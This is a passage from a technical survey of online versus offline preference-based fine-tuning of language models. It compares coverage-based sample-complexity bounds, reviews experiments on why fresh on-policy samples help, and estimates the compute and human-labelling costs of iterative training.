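Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons needed for a given precision rather than multiplying it. For example, if a reference policy gives three responses 98%, 1% and 1% of the time, and their rewards are unrelated, D² is at most 99. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two batches then contain about 9,900 and 10,000 comparisons. Under the local coverage condition of Song and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues can prove only a bound of C/(βε), which is a million here. They leave open whether the smaller, additive bound also holds under local coverage.

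The second term matches how the number of comparisons grows with the required precision in Kim and colleagues' theorem for on-policy DPO. With R = 1/β, their R² divided by the squared distance also becomes 1/(βε). The two proofs are quite different, so this part of the count is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

Adding a bonus for uncertainty can remove the coverage term. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) analyse KL-UCB, which acts on optimistic reward estimates. A response's uncertainty is high if reward functions that agree on the past data can still assign it different rewards. The total shortfall over T rounds grows as (d_E/β)·log T, which translates into about d_E/(βε) labels. Here d_E is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier responses can still mispredict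 a new one.

Wu and colleagues also proved logarithmic regret without a bonus, but their constant is exponential in 1/β. Ignoring numerical factors, it is e^(2/β)/β, which is about 5 × 10¹⁸ at β = 0.05, whereas 1/β is 20. However, the KL-UCB theorem covers numerical ratings of single responses. The paper says standard techniques extend it to comparisons but does not carry out the extension.

### The bounds side by side

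Some algorithms need few labels but generate a great many responses. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count labels and responses separately and propose one such algorithm, SpannerSampling. The table includes SpannerSampling and the earlier methods, and omits constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the range of the reward. C is the reference's coverage, C_cov is coverability and d is the number of features.

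| Method | Labels needed | Error | Coverage or coverability | β | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline learning from reference pairs | at least βC/ε | 1/ε | multiplies the cost | through C | worst-case problem with linear features |
| On-policy DPO | about log(1/ε) batches of max( C, 1/(βε) ) | 1/ε | sets a minimum batch size | 1/β, and through C | linear features; the optimum's responses vary in every direction |
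| Two-stage sampling | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | 1/ε | adds to the cost | 1/β², and through D² | finite D² |
| Greedy sampling | e^(2/β)/(βε) | 1/ε | worst case built into the constant | exponential | bounded rewards |
| DPO with an optimal design | d/(βε) in each of two rounds | 1/ε | none | 1/β | linear features; a design that developers can compute |
| KL-UCB | d_E/(βε) | 1/ε | none | 1/β | numerical ratings; small eluder dimension |
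| XPO | C_cov/ε² | 1/ε² | multiplies by coverability | none | exact minimization in every round |
| SE-POPO | d/ε² | 1/ε² | none | requires a very small β | linear win probabilities |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(βε) for ε below β | 1/ε | affects generated samples only | 1/β | linear features |

The coverage constants in different rows measure different quantities. Kim and colleagues compare feature variances, while Foster and colleagues use the largest probability ratio between the optimum and the reference. Wu and colleagues define coverage for pairs by multiplying the ratios of the two responses, so a ratio of 1,000 for each gives a coefficient of a million.

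### Why passive sampling can both converge and fail

Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO converges exponentially fast if the first batch is at least as large as the coverage coefficient. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail for exponentially many rounds when that coefficient is exponential in 1/β. The two results are compatible because, in that case, the convergence theorem requires a first batch that is also exponentially large in 1/β.

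In Xie and colleagues' two-response problem at β = 0.01, the optimal policy gives the good response about 268,000 times as often as the reference policy does. The proof that passive sampling fails covers about 134,000 rounds, with one comparison each. A much larger first batch would probably contain the good response, and the policy could then start to learn from passive sampling.

Kim and colleagues' condition is even harder to meet here. Their C is the worst coverage among all policies as far from the optimum as the reference is. Some of these policies overshoot the optimum and almost never give the ordinary response, which raises C to about e⁵⁰. Their theorem therefore guarantees nothing for any realistic batch, so online DPO's failure does not contradict it.

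XPO avoids this requirement because coverability is only about 2 in the same problem. Coverability cannot exceed the reference's coverage of the whole policy class, since the reference is one of the data sources the definition allows. If the two are about equal, exploration helps little because the reference is already nearly as good a data source as any.

### Two worked cases

Suppose C is 1,000, the starting radius R is 5 and the target parameter distance is 0.1. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors in the batch size, offline learning needs C/0.1² = 100,000 comparisons. For on-policy DPO, the batch size is the larger of R²/0.1² = 2,500 and C = 1,000. It needs about ln(5/0.1) = 3.9 rounds, so four rounds of 2,500 are enough, for a total of 10,000 comparisons.

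If C is a million, the radius must increase from 5 to about 7, because C is at most e^(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5 and 1.2 million at R = 7. Offline learning then needs 100 million comparisons, and on-policy DPO needs about four rounds of a million. On-policy sampling saves a factor of 24 instead of 10, but its total is about three times the 1.4 million new comparisons collected for Llama 2. Smaller later batches could bring the total closer to a million, but the first batch alone would be too expensive for most developers.

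These targets are also very strict: with β = 1/R, the rewards span a range of about 2, and a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a shortfall of at most 0.002 in the first case and 0.0014 in the second. The next table adds a looser target of 0.05 and XPO with an assumed coverability of 10.

| Coverage | Target shortfall | Offline learning | On-policy DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 million |
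| 1,000 | 0.05 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 4,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0014 | 100 million | 4.2 million | 4.9 million |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 2.9 million | 2.5 million | 4,000 |

On-policy DPO does best when coverage is moderate and the target is strict. With poor coverage and a loose target, it hardly improves on offline learning, while XPO needs about 600 times fewer comparisons. This suggests exploring first, then refining with ordinary on-policy samples. Xie and colleagues did something like this in their experiment by phasing out the exploration bonus.

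These figures omit constants, so they are not labelling budgets. The constants in Kim and colleagues' one-step bound again raise the batch sizes into the billions, and XPO's factor for a reward range of 2 is about 3,000 by itself. Including the constants could therefore erase or reverse a tenfold difference between two methods in the table. The offline figures also come from a lower bound on the hardest problems, so an ordinary problem may need far fewer comparisons.

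The growth rates are more informative than the counts themselves. Halving ε doubles the number of comparisons on-policy DPO needs for precision and quadruples XPO's total. Making coverage a thousand times worse multiplies the offline count by a thousand, but doesn't change XPO's if coverability stays the same.

### When generating responses is the bottleneck

XPO's count of 4,000 labels ignores the work of finding responses worth labelling. Foster and colleagues study this work in a model where the learner can sample from the reference or any other policy in its class, but can't list all possible responses. They prove (Theorem 2.1) that coverage limits the number of samples even when it doesn't limit the number of labels. Unless the learner labels at least an eighth as many responses as exist, it must generate at least the order of

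min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C )

samples on some problem.

The problem behind this result has one prompt and one hidden good response. The learner can sample from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about C samples. It can also try other policies, but only those whose parameters point almost exactly towards the hidden response are likely to produce it, and finding one takes a number of attempts exponential in d. Exploration can therefore reduce the number of labels needed here, but it doesn't make the good response easier to find.

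SpannerSampling generates many samples to reduce the number of labels it needs. In its first phase, it generates many pairs from the reference, but requests labels only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that the labelled pairs hardly cover. The number of labels stays bounded however many pairs it generates. In the second phase, it repeatedly fits a reward model and samples from the resulting policy, but treats a response's estimated advantage as zero if the response differs from a reference response in a direction that is still uncertain. This keeps most probability ratios within about C, so the algorithm can sample from the policy by generating reference responses and rejecting most of them.

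With a coverage of one million, a target of 0.05 and ten features, the bound on labels is about 56,000, again without constants. The corresponding bound on generated samples is about 6 × 10¹⁷. The lower bound on generated samples is at most a million, and Foster and colleagues leave open how much of the gap a better algorithm could close. Even after training, the policy needs up to about C reference samples for each response.

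Changing the loss function does not solve the problem in general. XPO and online DPO both collect data by sampling from policies in the class they are training. Foster and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that no such method can keep both the number of labels and the running time polynomial on every linear problem, even if the running time may grow as a power of exp(1/β). The proof assumes a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. It encodes a logical formula in the features, so that finding a policy with informative responses requires satisfying as many of the formula's clauses as possible.

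XPO's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the learner can minimize its objective exactly. The features of a real language model are unlikely to encode a hard logic puzzle, so gradient descent may still find useful policies. But XPO's small label count doesn't guarantee that training will be feasible.

Exploring partial responses could require far fewer samples. If the optimal policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the reference policy does, it can still make a 20-token response more than a million times as likely. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose number of samples depends on the largest probability ratio for a single token, which is 2 in this example. This algorithm requires the optimal policy to have a linear form at every token, and they describe the result as a proof of concept. They prove their guarantees for numerical rewards and say that the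 main algorithm extends readily to comparisons.

### Measuring coverage on a real model

To find out which regime a model is in, a developer could start by sampling many responses to each prompt and counting the good ones. If one in 1,000 is good, a policy that gave only good responses, in the same proportions as the model does, would have a coverage coefficient of 1,000. If none of 10,000 samples is good, the success rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, so the coefficient is at least about 3,300.

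Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that picking the best of several responses from the reference model competes with well-tuned PPO in open-ended conversation. They also note that reference models can solve most of the mathematics problems in earlier studies when given several attempts. Encouragingly, good responses therefore can't be extremely rare on these common tasks, but these results are weak evidence about harder ones.

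Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measured coverage directly on small models. For a target distribution π and a model π̂, they define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N, with y drawn from π.

Coverage can be measured by the share of the target's responses that the model produces at most 1/N as often as the target does. Chen and colleagues prove that this share determines, up to constants, how far the best of N samples from the model can fall short of the target. Unlike the maximum ratio of the target's probability to the model's, it isn't dominated by a single odd response.

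The researchers trained models on a graph-reasoning task whose true data distribution they knew. During training, the KL divergence from that distribution fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was a better predictor than KL divergence of whether any of N samples would succeed. The final KL divergence also grew in proportion to response length, while final coverage did not depend on length.

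A large KL divergence is weak evidence of poor coverage. Chen and colleagues show that Cov_N is at most KL/(log N − 1). For a KL divergence of 27, the lowest value in HyPO's summarization runs, the bound guarantees a Cov_N of at most one half only when N is at least e⁵⁵. Actual coverage could be far better than the bound guarantees.

Outside such controlled tasks, nobody knows the target's probabilities, and Chen and colleagues say that the coverage profile can't be estimated in general. They propose measurable quantities to use in its place when choosing between versions of a model. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) lists several competing coverage conditions and leaves open whether a guarantee for preference learning could depend on fewer parameters.

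With preference data, a developer can use a reward model to roughly estimate the ratio π\*/π_ref by scoring a large sample of the reference's responses. The ratio equals exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over those responses. The estimate can reveal that data is thin, but not that a response is missing from the sample. In the two-response problem at β = 0.01, there is about a 96% chance that 10,000 reference samples are all the ordinary response. The estimated ratio is then 1, which looks like perfect coverage, although the true ratio is 268,000.

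To detect a missing response, the developer needs good responses from another source. If that source is a stronger model with known probabilities, the developer can sample its responses and calculate how much less likely each one is under the reference model. Chen and colleagues identify this as the exception, where coverage can be measured. This measures how well the reference model covers the stronger model, which may itself be far from optimal.

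## Whether better coverage explains the measured gains

Nobody can directly measure how well a large model covers the optimum, so researchers test the coverage explanation with controlled experiments. They keep an online and an offline learner as similar as possible, then look for a change that closes the performance gap. In several of these tests, the online learner's labels come from a reward model trained on the same preference comparisons that the offline learner uses. The online learner then has fresh samples but no new preference information, so it isn't obvious why it should do better.

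### Giving an offline learner the online data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a stand-in for human raters, and relabelled four public datasets with it: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena conversations. They then trained the offline learner, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, on these comparisons with the IPO loss. The online learner used the same loss on pairs of its own responses, labelled by a second preference model with 770 million parameters that was trained on the relabelled comparisons.

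The online and offline learners depended on the same stand-in for human judgements. The online learner used more compute, because it also had to generate responses and needed a preference model, so Tang and colleagues compared the two at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They searched over learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline learner only. The online learner still did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the clearest gains on summaries and helpfulness.

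Tang and colleagues then saved all the data the online run had generated, 4,000 batches of 32 labelled pairs. An offline learner that trains on these batches in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences, so they shuffled the pairs, keeping the same prompts, responses and labels. On most of the datasets, an offline learner trained on the shuffled pairs did little better than the original offline one.

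By the usual definition of coverage, the shuffled data cover the online run's final policy well. For example, if that policy changed little over the last tenth of training, about a tenth of the data comes from policies close to it, so the final policy is at most about 10 times as likely to produce any given response as the data distribution is. Tang and colleagues conclude that data coverage alone can't explain the gap.

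### Why good coverage might not be enough

This result is evidence against the simplest coverage explanation, that online methods do better because they end up with a broader dataset. It is weaker evidence against the theorems, because their bounds depend on both a coverage constant and the error on the training data. These bounds guarantee little for a learner that fits its data badly, and the offline policies ranked only 60–70% of their original training pairs correctly. The order of the data wouldn't matter for a learner that fitted the labels as well as possible.

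The problem therefore seems to lie in how gradient descent uses the data, and several other results fit this explanation. With a simpler loss that fine-tunes the policy on the better response in each pair, shuffled data gave about the same results as online training. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks. On Chatbot Arena, the gap was already small at the original size. Light shuffling that kept the data roughly in order did no harm, so samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

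Tang and colleagues ran the test with the IPO loss, which makes the result harder to interpret. IPO's optimum depends on which responses each response is compared with, whereas DPO's does not under the Bradley–Terry model. An online run ends with pairs from its latest policy, but training on the shuffled pairs has a target averaged over the whole run. Tang and colleagues expect DPO to behave similarly.

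In another experiment, Tang and colleagues drew both responses in every pair from the finished online policy and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. The labels were better than those in the online run, and the responses were better than most of that run's, yet the offline learner improved only slightly on its starting point. They suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes that the data source can produce every possible response. If so, this is itself a coverage failure, because the data cover the good policy's responses but not the ordinary ones that the learner still writes.

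Suppose a model gives an ordinary response 99% of the time and two better responses, A and B, 0.5% of the time each. Annotators compare only A with B and prefer A three times out of four. If each response has its own parameter and β = 1, DPO raises A to 0.9% and lowers B to 0.3%. The model still gives the ordinary response almost 99% of the time because annotators never compared it with A or B.

The bound behind HyPO's proof also requires data that cover the responses of both the optimal policy and the policy being trained. Consistent with this, the dataset experiments found that pairs with one response from the starting model and one from a partly trained online policy worked better than pairs from two different online policies. A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

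### When the best responses are rare

If coverage matters, fresh samples should help most when the reference rarely produces the best responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by changing which responses earned the highest reward. They also varied the age of the samples by having the policy generate them in batches of 64 to 256, while each PPO update used 64. With the largest batch, some samples were three updates old when PPO trained on them. Within each task, all batch sizes used the same preference labels and reward model.

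In one task studied by Tajwar and colleagues, the best response was the shortest possible, which the reference model rarely produced. Fresher samples led to faster learning and shorter responses. In another task, the best length was the dataset's average, and the age of the samples barely mattered. A third task again rewarded short responses, but the researchers truncated about 95% of the preference data so that it no longer resembled the reference model's output. Fresh samples had their largest advantage in this task, measured by the reward model's score.

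The coverage account predicts this pattern, but the result doesn't show that fresh samples work by producing more informative labels, because the reward model was never trained on them. A smaller test used 10-token responses and the true reward instead of a learned one. Fresh samples still sped up learning, especially when the best responses were rare. They did so by helping the policy find good responses, since there was no reward estimate to improve.

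Other explanations also fit the pattern. When the optimum is close to the reference, the policy needs little change, so most methods should do well. In the average-length task, offline DPO, on-policy DPO and PPO performed about equally.

### Verification as a rival explanation

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that online methods outperform offline ones because judging a response is easier to learn than writing one. Three of the paper's five authors also co-wrote Song and colleagues' paper on coverage.

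They start from the premise that sampling from the policy creates no new human judgements, and that a reward model can lose information from the comparisons it was trained on but can't add any. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF and DPO have the same solutions regardless of coverage. This is consistent with the separation that Song and colleagues proved, because their proof assumes that the reward model is bounded and DPO's implicit reward is not.

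To see where practice departs from this result, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries with offline and online DPO, using the same starting checkpoint, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same when both had fewer human comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

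This design rules out differences in the loss, the optimizer and the amount of human data as explanations for the gain. It does not equalize compute, because only the online learner needed a reward model and 25 samples per post. It also changes the reward gap within each pair. If rewards are normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst of 25 responses is on average about three and a half times the gap between two random ones.

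Swamy and colleagues then test several other explanations. They point out that HyPO's KL penalty does not close the gap with fully online methods, and that their own two learners perform differently despite having the same regularizer. To test whether extra samples make optimization easier, they add new prompts and nearly triple the online training set, but the win rate barely changes.

One proposed explanation for the gains from online training has two steps. The reward model first learns a fairly simple rule for recognizing good summaries, which takes fewer comparisons than learning to write them. Online training then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies. DPO still has to solve the harder problem of learning to write good summaries, because its implicit reward is built from next-token probabilities. To set those correctly,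 the model has to account for everything that might follow each token.

Several measurements support this. An ordinary reward model, which gives one score to a whole response, predicted held-out preferences better than a model that added up token scores, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The three ranked in the same order at picking the best of many sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Tang and colleagues' preference models were also more accurate than policies of the same size.

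However, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between how accurately their policies ranked pairs of responses and how often those policies won. Their online policies ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly, but wrote better responses than the offline ones. The verification account must therefore rest on the separate reward model and how online training uses it.

### Two tasks where the gap disappears

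If the verification account is correct, online training should have no advantage when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this by reducing summaries to two words, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length. With these summaries, an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about one point.

They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. A perfect judge would have to know the human summary for every post, and it could then copy that summary out. Online training did not improve results here, although another epoch of offline DPO helped slightly.

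Both results fit the prediction, but neither rules out coverage as an explanation. There are also far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. In the ROUGE-L test, a learned reward model labelled the fresh samples, and it may have predicted ROUGE-L too poorly to help. Labelling those samples with ROUGE-L itself would have shown whether the problem was the samples or the labels.

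One of the paper's other experiments supports the coverage explanation more than the paper suggests. It replaced the human comparisons, whose responses came from many different models, with pairs of summaries from the starting model, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO and a first round of online DPO then performed about equally, so the first-round gap largely disappeared when the offline responses came from the model being trained. The verification account would predict an advantage for the online learner here too, because that learner still used a separate reward model. But GPT-4o both labelled the offline learner's data and judged the results, which may have hidden such an advantage.

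A further round of online training, starting from the offline DPO policy, still improved the model. The reward model had learned only from pairs that the starting model wrote, so its judgements must have generalized to the new policy's summaries. Coverage alone can't explain the improvement, because the round added no information about preferences.

The two accounts therefore apply partly to different experiments. The coverage theorems for online DPO assume new labels from people or another source of true preferences. Kim and colleagues labelled both learners' data with a reward model that had not learned from the offline pairs, so each new batch could add information, and the argument that sampling adds none doesn't apply to their experiments.

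### How fresh the samples have to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model generating the training responses was updated to the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on chat prompts, where a reward model scored the responses. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses. Each task used the same labeller in every run. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

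| Sampler updated | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

Updating the sampler clearly helps, but on mathematics, updating it every 100 steps works as well as updating it every step. This agrees with the finding that light shuffling does no harm. It is also consistent with Kim and colleagues' theory, which requires coverage to improve from one round to the next but not at every update. GRPO, which has a different loss but also uses fresh samples, reached similar scores of 58.1 on MATH500 and 59.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

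The mathematics runs are the best evidence here that fresh samples matter independently of labeller quality. Online and offline learners shared an exact checker, so a learned reward model that generalizes better than the policy can't explain the gap. The amount of data may also have been equal. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the offline run's responses during training, which suggests that it kept drawing new ones from the frozen model. If so, they included the baseline missing from Kim and colleagues' experiment.

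However, the online and offline runs may not have used the same reference model. In some of the DPO runs, the reference was updated along with the sampler, which can't happen in an offline run. Updating the reference weakens the KL penalty over time, so part of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from its starting point. The reward model in the chat runs also favoured long responses, and responses grew longer during online training, although the AlpacaEval scores correct for length. The paper's standard errors don't show how much results vary between training runs.

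How stale the samples are probably depends on how far the policy has moved since it generated them, which varies with the learning rate and the task. The number of updates between refreshes is a poor measure of this. In the shortest-response task, Tajwar and colleagues saw slower learning with samples only three updates old, and Lanchantin and colleagues found a 100-step interval too unstable for chat.

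Fresh samples also didn't become more varied. In the mathematics runs, the policy's next-token choices became much less random during online training. If coverage explains these gains, it must be coverage of good responses near the current policy rather than of a wider range of responses.

### Pairs written by other models

Open post-training recipes provide evidence from complete training pipelines. *Tulu 3* (2024) came with models, datasets and code, so outsiders can repeat the training with preference pairs from a different source. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model family, describes a successful preference stage that depended on responses from other models.

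The Olmo developers found that further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made their model worse. But when they paired the same traces with even worse responses and trained with DPO, they got a useful training signal. They call this delta learning because it relies more on the difference in quality between the two responses than on the quality of either one.

This comparison keeps the preferred responses the same and changes how training uses them. It shows that DPO can improve a model without samples from that model, but not whether on-policy pairs would have worked better. It also seems to conflict with the dataset experiments of Tang and colleagues, in which greater contrast alone didn't help. One possible explanation is that the Olmo model had already learned most of what it could from imitation, so it may have given such traces a fairly high probability.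 Pairs from another model could then be close to the Olmo model's own output.

In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of delta learning, DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality performed about as well as DPO on all 16,500, and better in some settings. This slightly weakens the objection that online learners do better because they see more pairs, but strengthens the objection that they do better because best-and-worst sampling gives them pairs with more contrast. Swamy and colleagues did not control for contrast when they compared online and offline DPO.

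The choice of generating models may also matter. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on data from one pair of models with DPO on data from several pairs. In one set of results, the average gain over seven benchmark scores was 0.55% for single pairs, 0.79% for a few pairs combined and 1.45% for a larger number. Most of the 1.45% gain comes from one benchmark. Without it, the three averages are 0.26%, 0.58% and 0.63%, so combining a few pairs still helps, but adding more makes little difference. Using more than one source may therefore improve coverage without any samples from the trained model.

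## What fresh samples and labels cost

Collecting fresh samples takes time and money. The policy must generate the responses, and the reference model must compute their log-probabilities for the log-ratios in the loss. A person or another model may also have to judge them. Between updates, annotators can sit idle while the GPUs run, and GPUs can sit idle while annotators work. Every extra model also takes up memory.

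Generating responses is the slow part of the computation because a language model produces one token at a time and reads its weights from memory again at every step. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation, while training needs raw computing power. Scoring a finished response takes only one pass because the model can process all the tokens together. In offline DPO, a developer can score the responses before training and store the results, but fresh responses have to be scored as they arrive.

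### What each remedy adds to offline DPO

Offline DPO needs two models, the policy and the reference model. At two bytes per parameter, each extra model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, and a judge with 32 billion takes up 64 GB, which is most of the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

| Remedy | Fresh responses | New labels | Extra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | none | none | none |
| PEPO | none | none | several small adapters, which all run for every answer after training |
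| HyPO | two per prompt | none | none |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | one or more per prompt | none from people | reward model and value network |
| Iterative DPO | two or more per prompt | one or more per pair | reward model or judge, unless people label |
| Iterative DPO with XPO's bonus | as for iterative DPO | as for iterative DPO | as for iterative DPO |
| Logit mixing | two per prompt | one per pair | as for iterative DPO, with the reference also running during generation |

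HyPO preserves DPO's memory efficiency but not its computational efficiency, although Song and colleagues claim that it preserves both. In their own summarization experiments, DPO took one to two hours on four GPUs, and HyPO took four to five. In their chat experiments, one epoch on eight A100 GPUs took 3 hours with DPO and 18 hours with HyPO.

XPO's bonus adds almost no computation to a step because it uses the policy's log-probability of a response in the labelled pair, which the DPO loss already requires. The labels cost far more than this computation. Xie and colleagues say that XPO matched passive methods with significantly less preference data, but its gains were within the variation between random seeds.

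Both the bonus and HyPO's penalty add a weight to tune, and tuning can take more compute than training. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an energy audit of the Olmo 3 models, final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours and development runs took another 65,322.

### A budget for three rounds

The next table compares pairs of random responses with pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses. Both use Dong and colleagues' schedule of three rounds with 20,000 prompts each.

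| Item | Two random responses | Best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Generated responses | 120,000 | 480,000 |
| Training pairs | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Responses to score under the reference | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Reward-model scores, if a reward model labels | 120,000 | 480,000 |
| Comparisons, if a person or pairwise judge labels | 60,000 | 600,000 |

An annotator can find the best and worst of eight responses to a prompt with ten comparisons. The annotator compares the responses in four pairs, then uses three comparisons to find the best of the four winners and three to find the worst of the four losers. Needing ten comparisons per prompt makes best-and-worst pairing impractical with human annotators, but a reward model only has to score each response once.

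Published prices for a human comparison range from $0.10 to more than $10. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price as of 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of AI feedback below one cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated $1.30 to $1.55 for a human label by dividing the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset by its size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on reward models trained on curated preferences, gives $0.10 to $0.70.

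| Label | Price each | 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | $1 to over $10 | $60,000 to over $600,000 |
| Human, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30–1.55 | $78,000–93,000 |
| Human, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 | $6,000–42,000 |
| AI with 32 votes, Banerjee and colleagues | $0.010–0.019 | about $600–1,150 |

Much of the variation in labeling cost probably comes from reading time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a difficult query. At that speed, 60,000 comparisons take about 7,000 hours. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid annotators £9 an hour, or about $12. At that wage, a 419-second comparison would cost $1.40 before platform fees. The same study paid only 8 cents per label because its annotators classified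 short TikTok comments.

Annotators can also give more information in nearly the same reading time. When they chose a winner and also marked the passages they liked and disliked, each item took 455 seconds and yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. These pairs come from the same two answers, so they are less useful than ten separate comparisons.

Banerjee and colleagues collected AI labels by taking 32 votes on each pair from Qwen3 32B, and this judging accounted for about 99% of the cost of their synthetic data. A single vote costs $0.0003 to $0.0006, or $19 to $36 for the whole budget.

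Generation looks even cheaper at the hosted prices they used for an 8-billion-parameter model, $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens. With 200-token prompts and 500-token responses, 120,000 responses cost about $6 and 480,000 cost about $24.

HyPO's timings suggest a much higher figure in practice. Its chat run added 15 hours on eight GPUs, or 120 GPU-hours, which comes to $240 at the $2 per hour that *Olmo 3* assumes for an H100. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training prompts, so HyPO generated roughly as many responses as the two-response budget. The added time covers both generating those responses and training on them. A hosting company can also keep its GPUs busy with requests from many customers, while a simple training loop stops generating whenever it updates the model.

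Even at $240, generation is a tiny part of a budget that includes human labels. It becomes the main expense when a judge votes only once on each pair or when responses are very long. The Olmo 3 developers used about 115,000 GPU-hours for their final reinforcement learning runs, in which a program checked the answers to reasoning problems. That was 59 times as many as they used for their final DPO runs. For a smaller project, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimated that DPO would take 32.6 hours on one H100 and GRPO about 80 hours on two to four H100s, which is roughly five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

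### Waiting for annotators and long responses

Human labels also take time. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team had fewer than 20 annotators, who together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, each round of 20,000 pairs takes seven to ten weeks, and all three rounds take 20 to 30. A larger workforce would be faster, but the textbook says developers have to book annotators weeks ahead for subjects such as mathematics and programming.

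One account describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and says a small contract costs about $500,000. Developers spend the first weeks correcting the instructions, and they discard more of the early data than the later data. They hope to see most of the improvement in the later weeks, but if training hasn't worked by then, they have to keep buying comparisons of responses from a model they don't trust.

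With automatic labels, the main wait is for the longest responses. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, explains that a batch is complete only when its slowest response is finished, so most GPUs sit idle waiting for it. If 31 GPUs finish in two minutes and one takes ten, the 32 GPUs are busy 23% of the time on average.

Generating fresh responses can take far more compute than training on them. In Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning runs, generation took about 69% of the GPU-hours. The GPUs reserved for training took the rest, but they spent about 75% of their time waiting for responses, so updating the model used only about 8% of the total. The responses were long reasoning traces, so the training GPUs would probably spend less time waiting with a chat model.

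Asynchronous systems reduce the waiting by generating new responses while the model trains on finished ones. This shortened the average step from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trained a model on machine-learning engineering tasks. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report training 2.5 times as fast on a tool-use task without losing performance. Saving time lowers the bill only if the asynchronous run doesn't need more GPUs. Miles requires separate GPUs for generation and training in asynchronous mode.

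The disadvantage is that some responses come from an older policy. Many reinforcement learning methods correct for this by weighting each sample by a probability ratio, but *Stable Asynchrony* found that a few stale samples with extreme weights can then dominate an update. Its remedy includes lowering the learning rate when the weights become too uneven. *Part II* (2025), on the ROLL Flash system, instead limits how many versions behind the current policy a sample's policy may be. *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) avoids stale samples altogether by generating each iteration's responses from one policy and training on them as they finish.

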